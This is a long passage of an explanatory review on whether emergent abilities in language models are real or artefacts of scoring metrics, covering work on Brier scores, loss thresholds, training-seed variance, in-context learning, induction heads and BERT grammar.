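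The logarithmic axis was the right choice for checking whether small models were improving at all, because an ordinary axis would have hidden any improvement. But Berti and colleagues are right that it doesn't remove the large rise. The experiment also has the same weakness as the early studies. Its largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and four data points with a gap that wide can't show that the improvement was smooth throughout.

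### Two metrics and most of the reported jumps

Most of the other models with reported jumps were private, so the researchers used published results for these. They reasoned that if jumps come from changes in the models, a task that shows a jump should show it under every reasonable metric. They applied the breakthroughness score to the results of BIG-bench and found possible jumps under at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics. Wei's hand-made labels similarly showed jumps under only four metrics. Two of these, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of the labelled cases.

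The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those two metrics. If nearly all of them do, nearly all of the jumps will appear there whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-bench often scores one task in several ways, so jumps could also have appeared under the other metrics but mostly didn't. Berti and colleagues add that the search used a very strict cut-off, a breakthroughness score of 100. Four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90% would get only 8.5, although most people would call that a jump.

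The p^K explanation for exact match does not apply to multiple-choice grade, which depends only on how the model ranks the options. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 45% to 55% moves the grade from zero to full marks. The Brier score is an older, continuous metric. For two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, so the same change moves it only from 0.30 to 0.20, where lower is better.

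That threshold makes a single question flip from wrong to right, but it doesn't by itself make the score on a whole test jump, because different questions may flip at different scales. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the test score as the share of cases in which a hidden continuous score exceeds a threshold. This share can change sharply while the hidden scores move smoothly, but only if many of them lie close together and cross the threshold at about the same scale.

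Schaeffer and colleagues checked the effect on Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were available through BIG-bench. They rescored tasks that had shown a jump under multiple-choice grade, using the Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared. According to Berti and colleagues, they rescored only three tasks, and one of these, on Swahili proverbs, had shown no jump even under the original metric.

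Progress on individual questions can also be hard to predict even when the curve for a whole test is smoother. The three researchers and other colleagues found this in a follow-up, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which measured how closely each question's score followed training compute for five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On a benchmark of science questions, the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% once they compared the correct answer with the other options. Using the Brier score did not restore the lost correlation, and switching to accuracy weakened it further.

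A multiple-choice score can fall even when the right answer becomes more likely, because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a question has one right option and one wrong one. A smaller model gives the right option a probability of 2% and the wrong one 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. (The rest goes to text that isn't among the options.) The larger model is twice as likely to write the right answer, but that answer's share of the two options' combined probability falls from 67% to 44%, so the larger model picks the wrong option.

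### Making jumps in vision models

If harsh scoring causes jumps, researchers should be able to use it to produce a jump where nobody has seen one. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with networks that process images, because they knew of no reports of abrupt new abilities in those networks.

They began with autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. They trained a range of sizes on CIFAR100, a standard collection of small photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the narrow layer got wider. They then defined a harsher metric, the share of images whose error fell below a fixed cut-off. With certain cut-offs, the larger networks appeared to suddenly acquire the ability to reconstruct images.

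The other two experiments tested classification, and the researchers counted a set of images as correct only if the network got every image in it right. In one, transformers, the type of network behind language models, classified handwritten characters from many alphabets. In the other, a family of older convolutional networks classified handwritten digits. In both, accuracy on single images rose steadily with the number of parameters, while accuracy on sets of up to five images rose much more abruptly. For the digits, the rise looked most abrupt when the researchers also left out some of the model sizes.

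In AIhub's interview *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), Miranda described this as the reverse of the language experiments, because the researchers switched from a soft metric to a hard one and changed nothing else. The result is good evidence that scoring alone can cause a jump. It can't show how often this has happened with language models, since the researchers could choose the cut-offs and set sizes that produced the effect.

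### How far the claim goes

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* became more cautious between its 2023 preprint and the version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year. The preprint described the choice of metric as "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, while the conference version described it as "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". Both versions warn against concluding that language models cannot have emergent abilities. The later one allows that some abilities may appear abruptly while others only seem to.

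Many people encountered the claim in a stronger form. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer said that the mirage exists only because of the programmers' choice of metric, and that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". The experiments don't support that. They show that a smooth metric exists for certain tasks that models can already do, but to foresee a new ability, researchers would have to find the right metric before any model had that ability.

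Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, praised the paper in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) for separating the components of multistep tasks. But he thought it was wrong to call every jump a mirage, because some remain on single-step tasks or under continuous metrics. The paper's arguments can't settle those cases, which need separate experiments.

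Schaeffer and colleagues also worry that some apparent jumps are due to chance. BIG-bench has about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families of models, which makes some 88,000 combinations. With that many, progress would probably look sudden in a few.

### Whether a nearly right answer is worth anything

Jason Wei's main objection is that people often want an exact match. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei writes that someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38 and nothing else. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei sees no use in giving it partial credit and no principled way to decide how much credit to give.

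Quanta Magazine similarly defends partial credit by pointing out that 376 seems a much more accurate answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34. Miranda adds that a pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some marks, because nobody concludes from one slip that the pupil can't do mathematics.

The magazine's example works less well for the metric the paper used. Token edit distance counts wrong tokens and ignores their place value. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. If each digit is a token, an answer of 2724 has an edit distance of one, although it is wrong by 7,000. An answer of 9725 has the same edit distance but is wrong by only 1. The metric measures how much of the right string the model produced, which is useful for studying how it learns but poor for judging how wrong a sum is.

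*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, compares the problem to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to almost 100% over a short period. The steady growth explains the sudden success but doesn't make it an illusion. Many real tasks have similar hurdles, especially those that involve a long chain of reasoning, where one wrong step can spoil everything after it.

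Sinha and colleagues note that a model that succeeds at each step with probability p has an even chance of completing a task of about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a test of single steps, but it lengthens the task that the model can complete from about 69 steps to about 690. Someone who needs the whole task done would rightly see this as a new ability.

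So Wei is right about what users want from arithmetic, but this doesn't weaken the explanation of why the score rises so steeply. A jump can come from the metric and still matter. The NeurIPS paper comes close to accepting this when it says that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences. Its authors knew of no study of whether people's own judgements of quality have such thresholds.

### Choosing the metric afterwards

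Critics have called the smooth metrics a way of explaining jumps away, because Schaeffer and colleagues chose edit distance after seeing the curves they wanted to explain. With enough freedom in choosing a scale, one can make almost any rising curve look straight. Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy were already standard scores before anyone was looking for jumps.

The charge is only partly fair. The Brier score dates from 1950 and was already one of BIG-bench's metrics, and the researchers stress that such well-known scores capture gradual improvement. The conversion for exact match also leaves no room for adjustment, because the length of the answer fixes the exponent K, so nobody can change it to make a curve look smoother.

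The paper makes no prediction about a model that nobody had yet tested. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that it doesn't explain which metrics will improve abruptly or when, so in this sense the abilities are "still unpredictable". Similarly, Wei would consider a smooth substitute metric very significant if researchers could use it to predict a larger model's exact-match score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that they could.

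Addition at least has a clear forecasting method, which is to predict the accuracy on each digit and then combine those predictions. Other tasks have no obvious equivalent. As Windows on Theory notes, people may not know how to break a complex task into simple, predictable parts until some model has solved it.

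## Which jumps remain when the metric is changed?

Wei and colleagues had already found some jumps that remain under metrics that give partial credit, so harsh scoring does not explain every jump. Berti and colleagues name four of the tasks where this happens: modified arithmetic, naming chemical elements, transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, and translating French into English.

The translation case is the weakest of the four. Its metric, BLEU, counts how many runs of one to four words a translation shares with a human one. A run of four words matches only if all four are right, so BLEU is partly an all-or-nothing score. Exact match penalizes long answers because the probabilities of getting each token right multiply, but the name of an element is only a few tokens long, so this can't explain much of the rise on that task. However, the curves for these tasks have too few points to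 be strong evidence.

### Plotting ability against loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) got more data points by testing models throughout training. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, or roughly 60 to 70 per model. They tested the checkpoints on 12 datasets, covering six kinds of task in each language, and plotted the scores against training loss instead of model size.

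The number of parameters alone doesn't measure how much a model has learned, because a small model trained on a lot of text can have a lower loss than a large one trained on little. When Du and colleagues plotted scores against training compute, the three models followed separate curves on most tasks, but when they plotted scores against loss, the points fell on a single curve. The same was largely true of 28 more models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens. An ability that seems to require a large model may therefore only require a low loss, which a smaller model can reach with more training.

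On eight of the datasets, including trivia, reading comprehension and common sense, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams called C-Eval, the word problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of those problems. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 (a perplexity of 9) and then began to climb. The shared threshold is striking, but each Chinese test is so similar to an English one that this is closer to evidence from two tests than from four.

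The multiple-choice format can't fully explain the flat stretch on MMLU. RACE, a reading test, also uses multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples in the prompt, and scores on it rose from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the results differ because MMLU is harder. RACE supplies an article to answer from, while MMLU requires the model to know the subject already.

### The Brier score and the level of guessing

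Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. One was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. It showed the same turning point as accuracy. The other was the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢⱼ is the probability the model gives to option j of question i, and yᵢⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. (With two options, this version is twice the squared error on the correct option alone.)

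Du and colleagues argue that the fall in Brier score before the loss reached 2.2 was not progress on the task, though it looks like the gradual progress expected under the mirage argument. On a test with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Neither model uses the question, so a model can halve its Brier score just by becoming less confident. The models in the experiment scored below 0.75 only after the loss had passed the 2.2 threshold.

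The same reasoning weakens one result in the mirage paper, that jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models disappear under the Brier score. Du and colleagues believe that the published scores were divided by the number of options. If so, guessing would score 0.25 with two options, about 0.19 with four and 0.16 with five, and only the largest LaMDA model would have done better than guessing. The smooth curves would show small models becoming less overconfident while still unable to do the tasks. This argument depends on a guess about the paper's method, which Du and colleagues base on one score that would otherwise be implausibly low.

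They make a similar objection to *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, which found that the perplexity of correct options fell smoothly on almost all BIG-bench tasks. The wrong options were also becoming more probable, and the probabilities of correct and wrong options diverged only near the end of training, so the smooth improvement didn't mean the models were getting better at choosing the correct option.

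Too few questions can't explain the flat stretch on MMLU either. The test has 14,042 questions, so the random error on a score near 25% is only about 0.4 of a percentage point, and a rise to 27% would have been visible. The case is weaker for GSM8K, where Du and colleagues had only 1,319 questions and scored them by exact match, so they could have missed progress at very low pass rates.

### Whether a bend is a jump

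Du and colleagues propose a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. If L is the loss and η the threshold, then

performance above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where f increases as the loss falls. For a fixed amount of training data, they combine this with a scaling law for the number of parameters N, which is L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the floor and N₀ and α are fitted constants. Performance then leaves chance level at

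N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

A threshold in loss therefore produces a threshold in size, like those in the 2022 catalogue.

But the definition doesn't require f to be steep. If f starts from zero at the threshold, the curve is flat up to that point and then bends upward. Du and colleagues describe the climb as gradual as the loss falls below 2.2. Whether it is also a jump depends on how much extra scale it takes, which is hard to read from a graph of performance against loss. With a compute exponent of 0.05 and no floor, lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 takes about 2.5 times the compute. With the same exponent and a floor of 1.5, it takes about 22 times. The same climb could therefore be fairly abrupt in the first case and slow in the second.

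The experiment shows that a flat stretch can remain when the metric is changed, but it doesn't show that a jump can. The flat stretch still matters for forecasting, because the scores along it don't indicate that a climb will follow.

The threshold also comes from one set of models. Its value depends on the tokenizer and the training text, so a loss of 2.2 means something different for another developer's models. Du and colleagues found the general link between loss and scores in two other families, LLaMA and Pythia, but couldn't test the threshold in either. The largest Pythia model was still at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers had not released their checkpoints.

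Berti and colleagues add that the link is a correlation, and they suspect that the loss and the abilities have a common cause. They cite an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025), who continued training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on text in Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. One version was trained only on the new language, and another on a mix with 20% English. The two ended with almost the same perplexity in the new language but differed by up to seven percentage points on multiple-choice tests. In Basque, the version with English improved by eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other made no similar gain. The version without English had lost nearly all of its in-context learning in the first 2,000 steps. The experiment shows that equal loss doesn't guarantee equal abilities, which is compatible with Du and colleagues' result because theirs holds for a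 fixed training text.

### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

The overall score on a test can stay the same while scores on parts of it change. For example, four models, ordered from least to most compute, might score 30, 40, 35 and 60% on the easy half of a test and 20, 10, 15 and 40% on the hard half. Their overall scores would be 25, 25, 25 and 50%, so the overall score doesn't change until the last model.

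Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found this kind of pattern in 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks, MMLU and five from BIG-bench. They used their own variant of the Brier score:

score = −(1/K) Σₜ (qₜ − 1)²

where K is the number of questions and qₜ is the correct option's share of the probability that the model gives to all the options of question t. The minus sign makes higher scores better. Unlike the usual Brier score, this one ignores how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options. On Persian-QA, a BIG-bench task where accuracy rose suddenly, the new score rose smoothly. On MMLU and arithmetic it still rose sharply, so the change of metric removed one jump and left two.

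They then sorted the questions by how well models below the threshold had done on them. As compute increased, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, in a U shape. Scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and then rose again, so the early part of their curve is an inverted U. Below the threshold, the two trends roughly cancelled out. The overall score began to rise sharply at about the point where scores on the easiest questions started rising again and both groups were improving. On MMLU, this happened at about 3 × 10^22 operations of training compute, around a tenth of what the first models above chance in the 2022 catalogue had used.

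One of the hard questions shows how a larger model can do worse. The question is which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct option is "cold to hot without external energy". Models below the threshold gave it an average probability of 18%, and gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct without the "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation will do worse than one that guesses.

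For the easy questions, Wu and Lo suggest double descent, a known pattern in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. This explanation seems less convincing, because researchers usually attribute the rise in error to overfitting, and Du and colleagues point out that language models usually underfit their training text.

Part of the pattern may also come from the sorting, because Wu and Lo sorted the questions by the results of the same small models they then plotted. If those models became more confident with scale but no more accurate, they would do better on some questions by luck and worse on others. Sorting by the results would put the first kind in the easy group and the second in the hard group, so the two groups' results would diverge as the models grew, even if the questions were equally difficult. Averaging over many models removes some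 of this luck, but not the errors the models share. Sorting with one set of models and plotting another would be a better test.

Wu and Lo used the two trends to forecast the rise, with a method they call Slice-and-Sandwich. It divides the questions into three groups by difficulty and fits one curve to the easiest group and another to the hardest, using only models below the threshold. The forecast for the whole test is the average of the two curves extended to higher compute:

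F(x) = ½ [F_easy(x) + F_hard(x)]

where x is the logarithm of compute. A straight line, fitted to the same small models, converts this score into accuracy.

On MMLU, the method predicted the coming rise, but the usual S-shaped curve fitted to accuracy did not. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve gave a reasonable forecast but missed the acceleration. The method fits the easy group with a fifth-degree polynomial, which has no upper limit and can be far off outside the range of the data. On MMLU, the forecast was too high for easy questions and too low for hard ones, so the average was accurate partly because the errors cancelled. Wu and Lo also identified the threshold by eye from the full curve. Someone using the method before any model had passed the threshold wouldn't know how close it was. Berti and colleagues note that this dependence on hindsight may limit the method's use on new tasks.

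### Training each size only once

Nearly all the curves in this debate rest on one training run per model size. Zhao and colleagues instead trained 200 networks at each size to add long numbers, varying only the random seed. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some runs adding 40-digit numbers well and others failing almost completely. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs increased.

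A gradual rise in the chance that a training run succeeds can easily look like a jump. Suppose that a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 0%, and that the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%. Averaged over many runs, the scores are 9, 27, 45, 63 and 81%, which rise in a straight line. But a researcher who trains one model of each size might see 0, 0, 0, 90 and 90%. About 57% of such curves have a single clean jump, at a size that depends partly on luck, and most of the others go up and down.

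Zhao and colleagues' results look much like this. The most common score jumped at a certain width or depth, while the average over all runs rose more gradually. Some seeds gave curves that were among the most abrupt by the breakthroughness score, and others gave nearly linear ones, although the networks had the same training data and settings.

The runs still formed two clusters when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous metric instead of exact match, so the clusters were not a product of exact match. The new metric was the highest loss on any token in each answer, averaged over the answers. They used the highest loss because a single bad token makes the answer to a long sum wrong, and an average over the tokens would hide it.

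They then tried a real language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. Training it from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they made 80 runs that each replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random numbers, then continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10%, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or above. With more than 20%, every run scored about 25% or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter version reached that level with only 10%.

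The split also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers, but not in the general training loss, where the 80 runs formed a single cluster. This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer a model's abilities from its training loss. However, the split is limited evidence about knowledge, because the runs differed mainly in whether they had learned to give a multiple-choice answer at all.

Deeper networks did not always learn the same rule. In a third experiment, small networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules: move the main verb's auxiliary to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. Only the first rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a correct English question. With three layers, most runs scored around 70% on sentences where the rules gave different answers. With six, most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently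 applied the wrong rule.

One abrupt change remained in the addition experiments. Highly successful runs suddenly appeared at two attention heads per layer or, when depth varied, at three layers. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity the task requires, which can be well below the size at which most runs succeed. The number of runs limits the evidence for a sharp onset. If each run at a smaller size had a 1 in 200 chance of success, a batch of 200 would still contain no successes 37% of the time.

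It isn't known how many of the published jumps are due to luck, because nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a model as large as GPT-3. Three model families did rise above chance on MMLU at a similar amount of compute, which would be an odd coincidence if luck were the main cause, although the model sizes within each family were far apart.

Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang (2025) of two snapshots of a public leaderboard, one with 1,186 models and the other with 4,569. None of the leaderboard's twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition with model size. But pooling models with different training data and methods would smooth out jumps that occur at different sizes in different model families, just as averaging over seeds does.

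### Tasks that need examples in the prompt

Most tests in the 2022 catalogue put solved examples in the prompt. A higher score might therefore mean that larger models are better at learning from examples, rather than that they have gained a separate skill for each task. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* They gave 22 tasks to models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon). They compared results with and without examples, and with and without instruction tuning.

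According to Berti and colleagues, models given no examples scored only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. One exception tests knowledge of Hindu mythology, which mainly requires memory, and the other tests the grammar of nonsense words. Harsh scoring probably doesn't explain the low scores, because Lu and colleagues' metric also accepted correct answers worded differently from the expected one.

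Instruction-tuned models are harder to explain because they can do many tasks without examples. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) describe the evidence on this in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi also co-authored Lu's paper). In about 1,000 experiments, the tasks that instruction-tuned models solved without examples overlapped significantly with those that models solved from examples. Lu and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning probably lets a model use in-context learning without examples.

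In a follow-up, *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) instruction-tuned 90 models, starting from LLaMA-2 and Mistral base models. The tuned models' scores correlated significantly with the scores of their base models when those were given examples in the prompt. This supports the link between instruction tuning and in-context learning, but it doesn't prove that both rely on the same mechanism, because each pair of models had the same pretraining and tasks that are easy for one are likely to be easy for the other.

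If Lu and colleagues are right, one general ability, learning from the prompt, could account for most of the jumps on these tasks, so the jumps are not evidence of many separate reasoning skills that each appear at their own scale. Bonial and colleagues give an example of this ability. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", the base model of LLaMA 3 with 70 billion parameters answers 12, following the pattern in the two examples of adding one to each sum. Modified arithmetic, a task of this kind, counted as emergent in the 2022 catalogue while several simpler versions did not, perhaps because it depends more on learning from the prompt.

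This doesn't explain why in-context learning improves. Lu and colleagues say it becomes more powerful with scale until it is good enough for a particular task. Bonial and colleagues cite work on the Pythia models in which it strengthened with both size and further training. A general ability that improves gradually could become good enough for different tasks at different scales, but the experiments on the 22 tasks don't show that in-context learning improves gradually.

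The models Lu and colleagues tested also predate reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning. Berti and colleagues doubt that the conclusion applies to reasoning models, given how those models perform on school mathematics and graduate-level science. The finding is best read as an explanation of the earlier models' abilities, not as a limit on what later training can add.

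### Sorting the reported jumps

These explanations can overlap, since a task may need examples in the prompt, have a harsh metric, and give results that vary between runs. The table lists the cases where each explanation has direct support.

| Cause | Reported jumps | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | GPT-3's sums under exact match; accuracy on Persian-QA | A continuous metric gives a smoother curve |
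| Averaging over questions | MMLU and five BIG-bench tasks | Easy and hard questions follow opposite trends, though the sorting may exaggerate this |
| Prompting | Most of Lu and colleagues' 22 tasks | Models score near chance without examples |
| Single runs | Long addition; answering in multiple-choice format | Repeated runs form two clusters, but only small models have been tested |

The flat stretch on MMLU and C-Eval remains when the metric is changed, but the curve then bends upward, and this bend may or may not be steep in terms of compute. The sharp rises in modified arithmetic, transliteration and naming elements also remain when answers are given partial credit. These rises may be due to in-context learning or to chance differences between runs, and the published curves have too few points to tell.

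The clearest jump that remains comes from a controlled experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025), which Berti and colleagues describe. They trained models on web text mixed with a small share of invented biographies. Below a critical share, a model memorised almost none of the biographical facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Above it, the model began to learn them, and a similar transition occurred as model size increased. Both transitions appeared in the loss on held-out text, so harsh scoring can't be the cause. Gu and colleagues propose that a model has limited capacity and uses it where it reduces the total loss most, so the biographies get none until they are common enough, or the model is large enough, that learning them would reduce the loss more than further improvement on web text.

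## What changes inside a model when an ability appears?

Most of the jumps described so far are differences between finished models of different sizes. To find out what changes inside a network, researchers usually follow one model through training, because they can compare the last checkpoint that lacks an ability with the first one that has it. An ability that appears suddenly as models get larger may appear gradually during training, or vice versa.

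Suppose three models of increasing size need 500, 250 and 100 billion tokens of training (invented figures) before they abruptly acquire an ability, and their developers stop training all three at 300 billion. Only the two larger models have the ability, so a graph of ability against size shows a jump. If training had continued to 600 billion tokens, all three would have the ability and the graph would show no jump. An abrupt change during training therefore causes a jump across sizes only if smaller models acquire the ability later and training ends before some of them do. A wide gap between finished models can also appear without an abrupt change in any of them, if the ability grows gradually in every model but much faster in larger ones.

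### Heads that complete repeated text

Most of the internal changes that researchers have linked to new abilities involve attention heads. The usual kind of language model, a transformer, keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text and updates these lists layer by layer. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between positions. For each token, a head assigns weights, which add up to one, to that token and all earlier ones, and passes on a mixture of their information in those proportions. A head "attends" to the tokens with most of the weight, and its attention pattern is the whole table of weights for a text. The rest of the layer works on each position separately, so a model can use an earlier word only if some head gives that word enough weight.

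The best-studied example is the induction head, which helps a model continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. A head in an earlier layer has added information to each position about the token before it, so the position of "Dursley" records that "Mrs" came just before. An induction head in a later layer attends to positions whose record matches the current token and raises the probability of the token at those positions, in this case "Dursley". The same procedure works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training.

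Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied how induction heads form in 34 transformers. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This difference was less than 0.15 early in training and rose to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. A difference of 0.4 means that perplexity is about a third lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall loss curve had a small bump. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models got better at predicting later mentions of the Dursleys but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

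The timing alone is weak evidence that induction heads cause the improvement, so the researchers also intervened. One-layer models, which can't combine heads from two layers, never showed the improvement. When the researchers changed the design so that a single head could also use information about the preceding token, one-layer models did improve, and deeper models improved earlier than before. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning by this measure. For large models, the evidence was only correlational, from about 15 checkpoints per model.

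*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) tracks how an induction head forms in a network simple enough to describe with 19 numbers. Three of these numbers grew much larger than the others during training, and together they form the induction head. When the researchers allowed only those three to change, the head formed in nearly the same way, but slightly faster.

After the abrupt rise, Olsson and colleagues' score stayed at about 0.4 for the rest of training, and it was about the same in models of very different sizes. By this measure, in-context learning appears suddenly during training but does not jump with model size, except between one-layer and two-layer models.

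This measure differs from learning a task from solved examples, which most of the 2022 tests of emergent abilities required. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled either induction heads or function-vector heads, sparing those that scored highest as the other kind. Function-vector heads output a compact code for the task that the examples demonstrate, and adding this code to a model's computation can make the model do the task without examples. Disabling these heads greatly reduced accuracy on tasks with ten solved examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads.

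Many function-vector heads had behaved as induction heads earlier in training, and the reverse never happened. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps a model learn the more complex one. If so, the abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues found may be a preparatory step. It doesn't by itself explain the jumps on tasks that depend on examples in the prompt. Lu and colleagues attributed those jumps to in-context learning.

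### Grammar in BERT

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reports an abrupt internal change that came before a change in ability. Chen and colleagues trained three copies of BERT, an older language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. In trained BERT models, some attention heads connect grammatically related words. In "builds ugly nests", for example, one head may connect "nests" with the adjective "ugly" and another with the verb "builds". Chen and colleagues measured how often these connections matched a standard grammatical analysis.

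The matches increased sharply at about the same point in all three runs, and the loss fell steeply at the same time. The matches then levelled off while the loss continued to fall. Scores on a grammar test began to climb steeply only after that. The test consists of pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not, and a model gets a point for assigning the acceptable one a higher probability. These sharp changes remained when the researchers used continuous metrics.

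To check whether the attention structure was necessary, they added a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ discourages the structure and a negative one encourages it. When the structure was discouraged throughout training, grammar scores did not rise as they usually do. Encouraging it throughout helped at first but produced a worse model later. Discouraging it for only the first 3,000 steps temporarily gave better results than normal training. Chen and colleagues conclude that attention to grammatical neighbours is necessary for handling complex grammar but competes with other useful ways of predicting words.

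The experiment is better causal evidence than a match in timing. It is less informative about the form of the mechanism, because a network penalized for connecting a verb with its object would probably do badly on grammar whatever mechanism it used. Since all the models were the same size, the experiment can't show whether grammatical ability appears suddenly as models get larger.

An ability can appear suddenly even when the components behind it change gradually. Barez, Wu and colleagues describe two examples in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples long before it can solve new ones. The mechanism for the general rule grows steadily while accuracy on new examples is still at chance, and accuracy jumps when this mechanism takes over from memorisation. In some controlled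 experiments on in-context learning, many attention heads gradually came to behave like induction heads, and their combined effect produced a sharp change. In principle, researchers could find early signs of an ability by monitoring the right component, but Barez and colleagues report that nearly all such signs were found in hindsight, by researchers who had studied the finished mechanism and then looked for it in earlier checkpoints.

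### Ten runs of each Pythia model

BERT and the models with induction heads changed suddenly during training, but those results don't show how the timing depends on a model's size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied sudden changes and model size together. It used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size, each from a different seed. Each run has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten from the first 512 steps, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

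Each test was a single prompt with one correct next token. In the main example, the prompt contained a string of characters followed by the same string without its last character, which the model had to supply. A run counted as having the ability if the correct token was the most probable one at the final checkpoint. To find the first checkpoint where this was true, the researchers tested one in the middle of the run, kept the half that had to contain the change, and repeated this until two neighbouring checkpoints remained. They took the midpoint between these two as the point of emergence. This method works only if a model never loses the ability after gaining it, which they checked.

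All ten runs learned to complete the string at 160 and 410 million parameters, while some runs at smaller sizes never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, but runs of the same size that differed only in their seed learned it at widely different times. In the addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the seed affected whether a run succeeded, and here it also affected when.

Within a training run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Probability is a continuous metric, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the rise. But a graph of probability can still hide early progress, because an increase from one in a million to one in a thousand looks flat even though it lowers the loss on that token by 6.9 nats.

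### Copying attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

To find out what had changed between the two neighbouring checkpoints, Baherwani and colleagues gave the prompt to the later one and recorded each head's attention pattern. They then gave the same prompt to the earlier checkpoint, replacing one head's pattern with the same head's pattern from the later checkpoint and changing nothing else. Repeating this for each head showed how much each pattern raised the probability of the correct token. They excluded heads whose attention had merely shifted towards the first token of the text, which is common in trained models, and kept the 16 with the largest effect.

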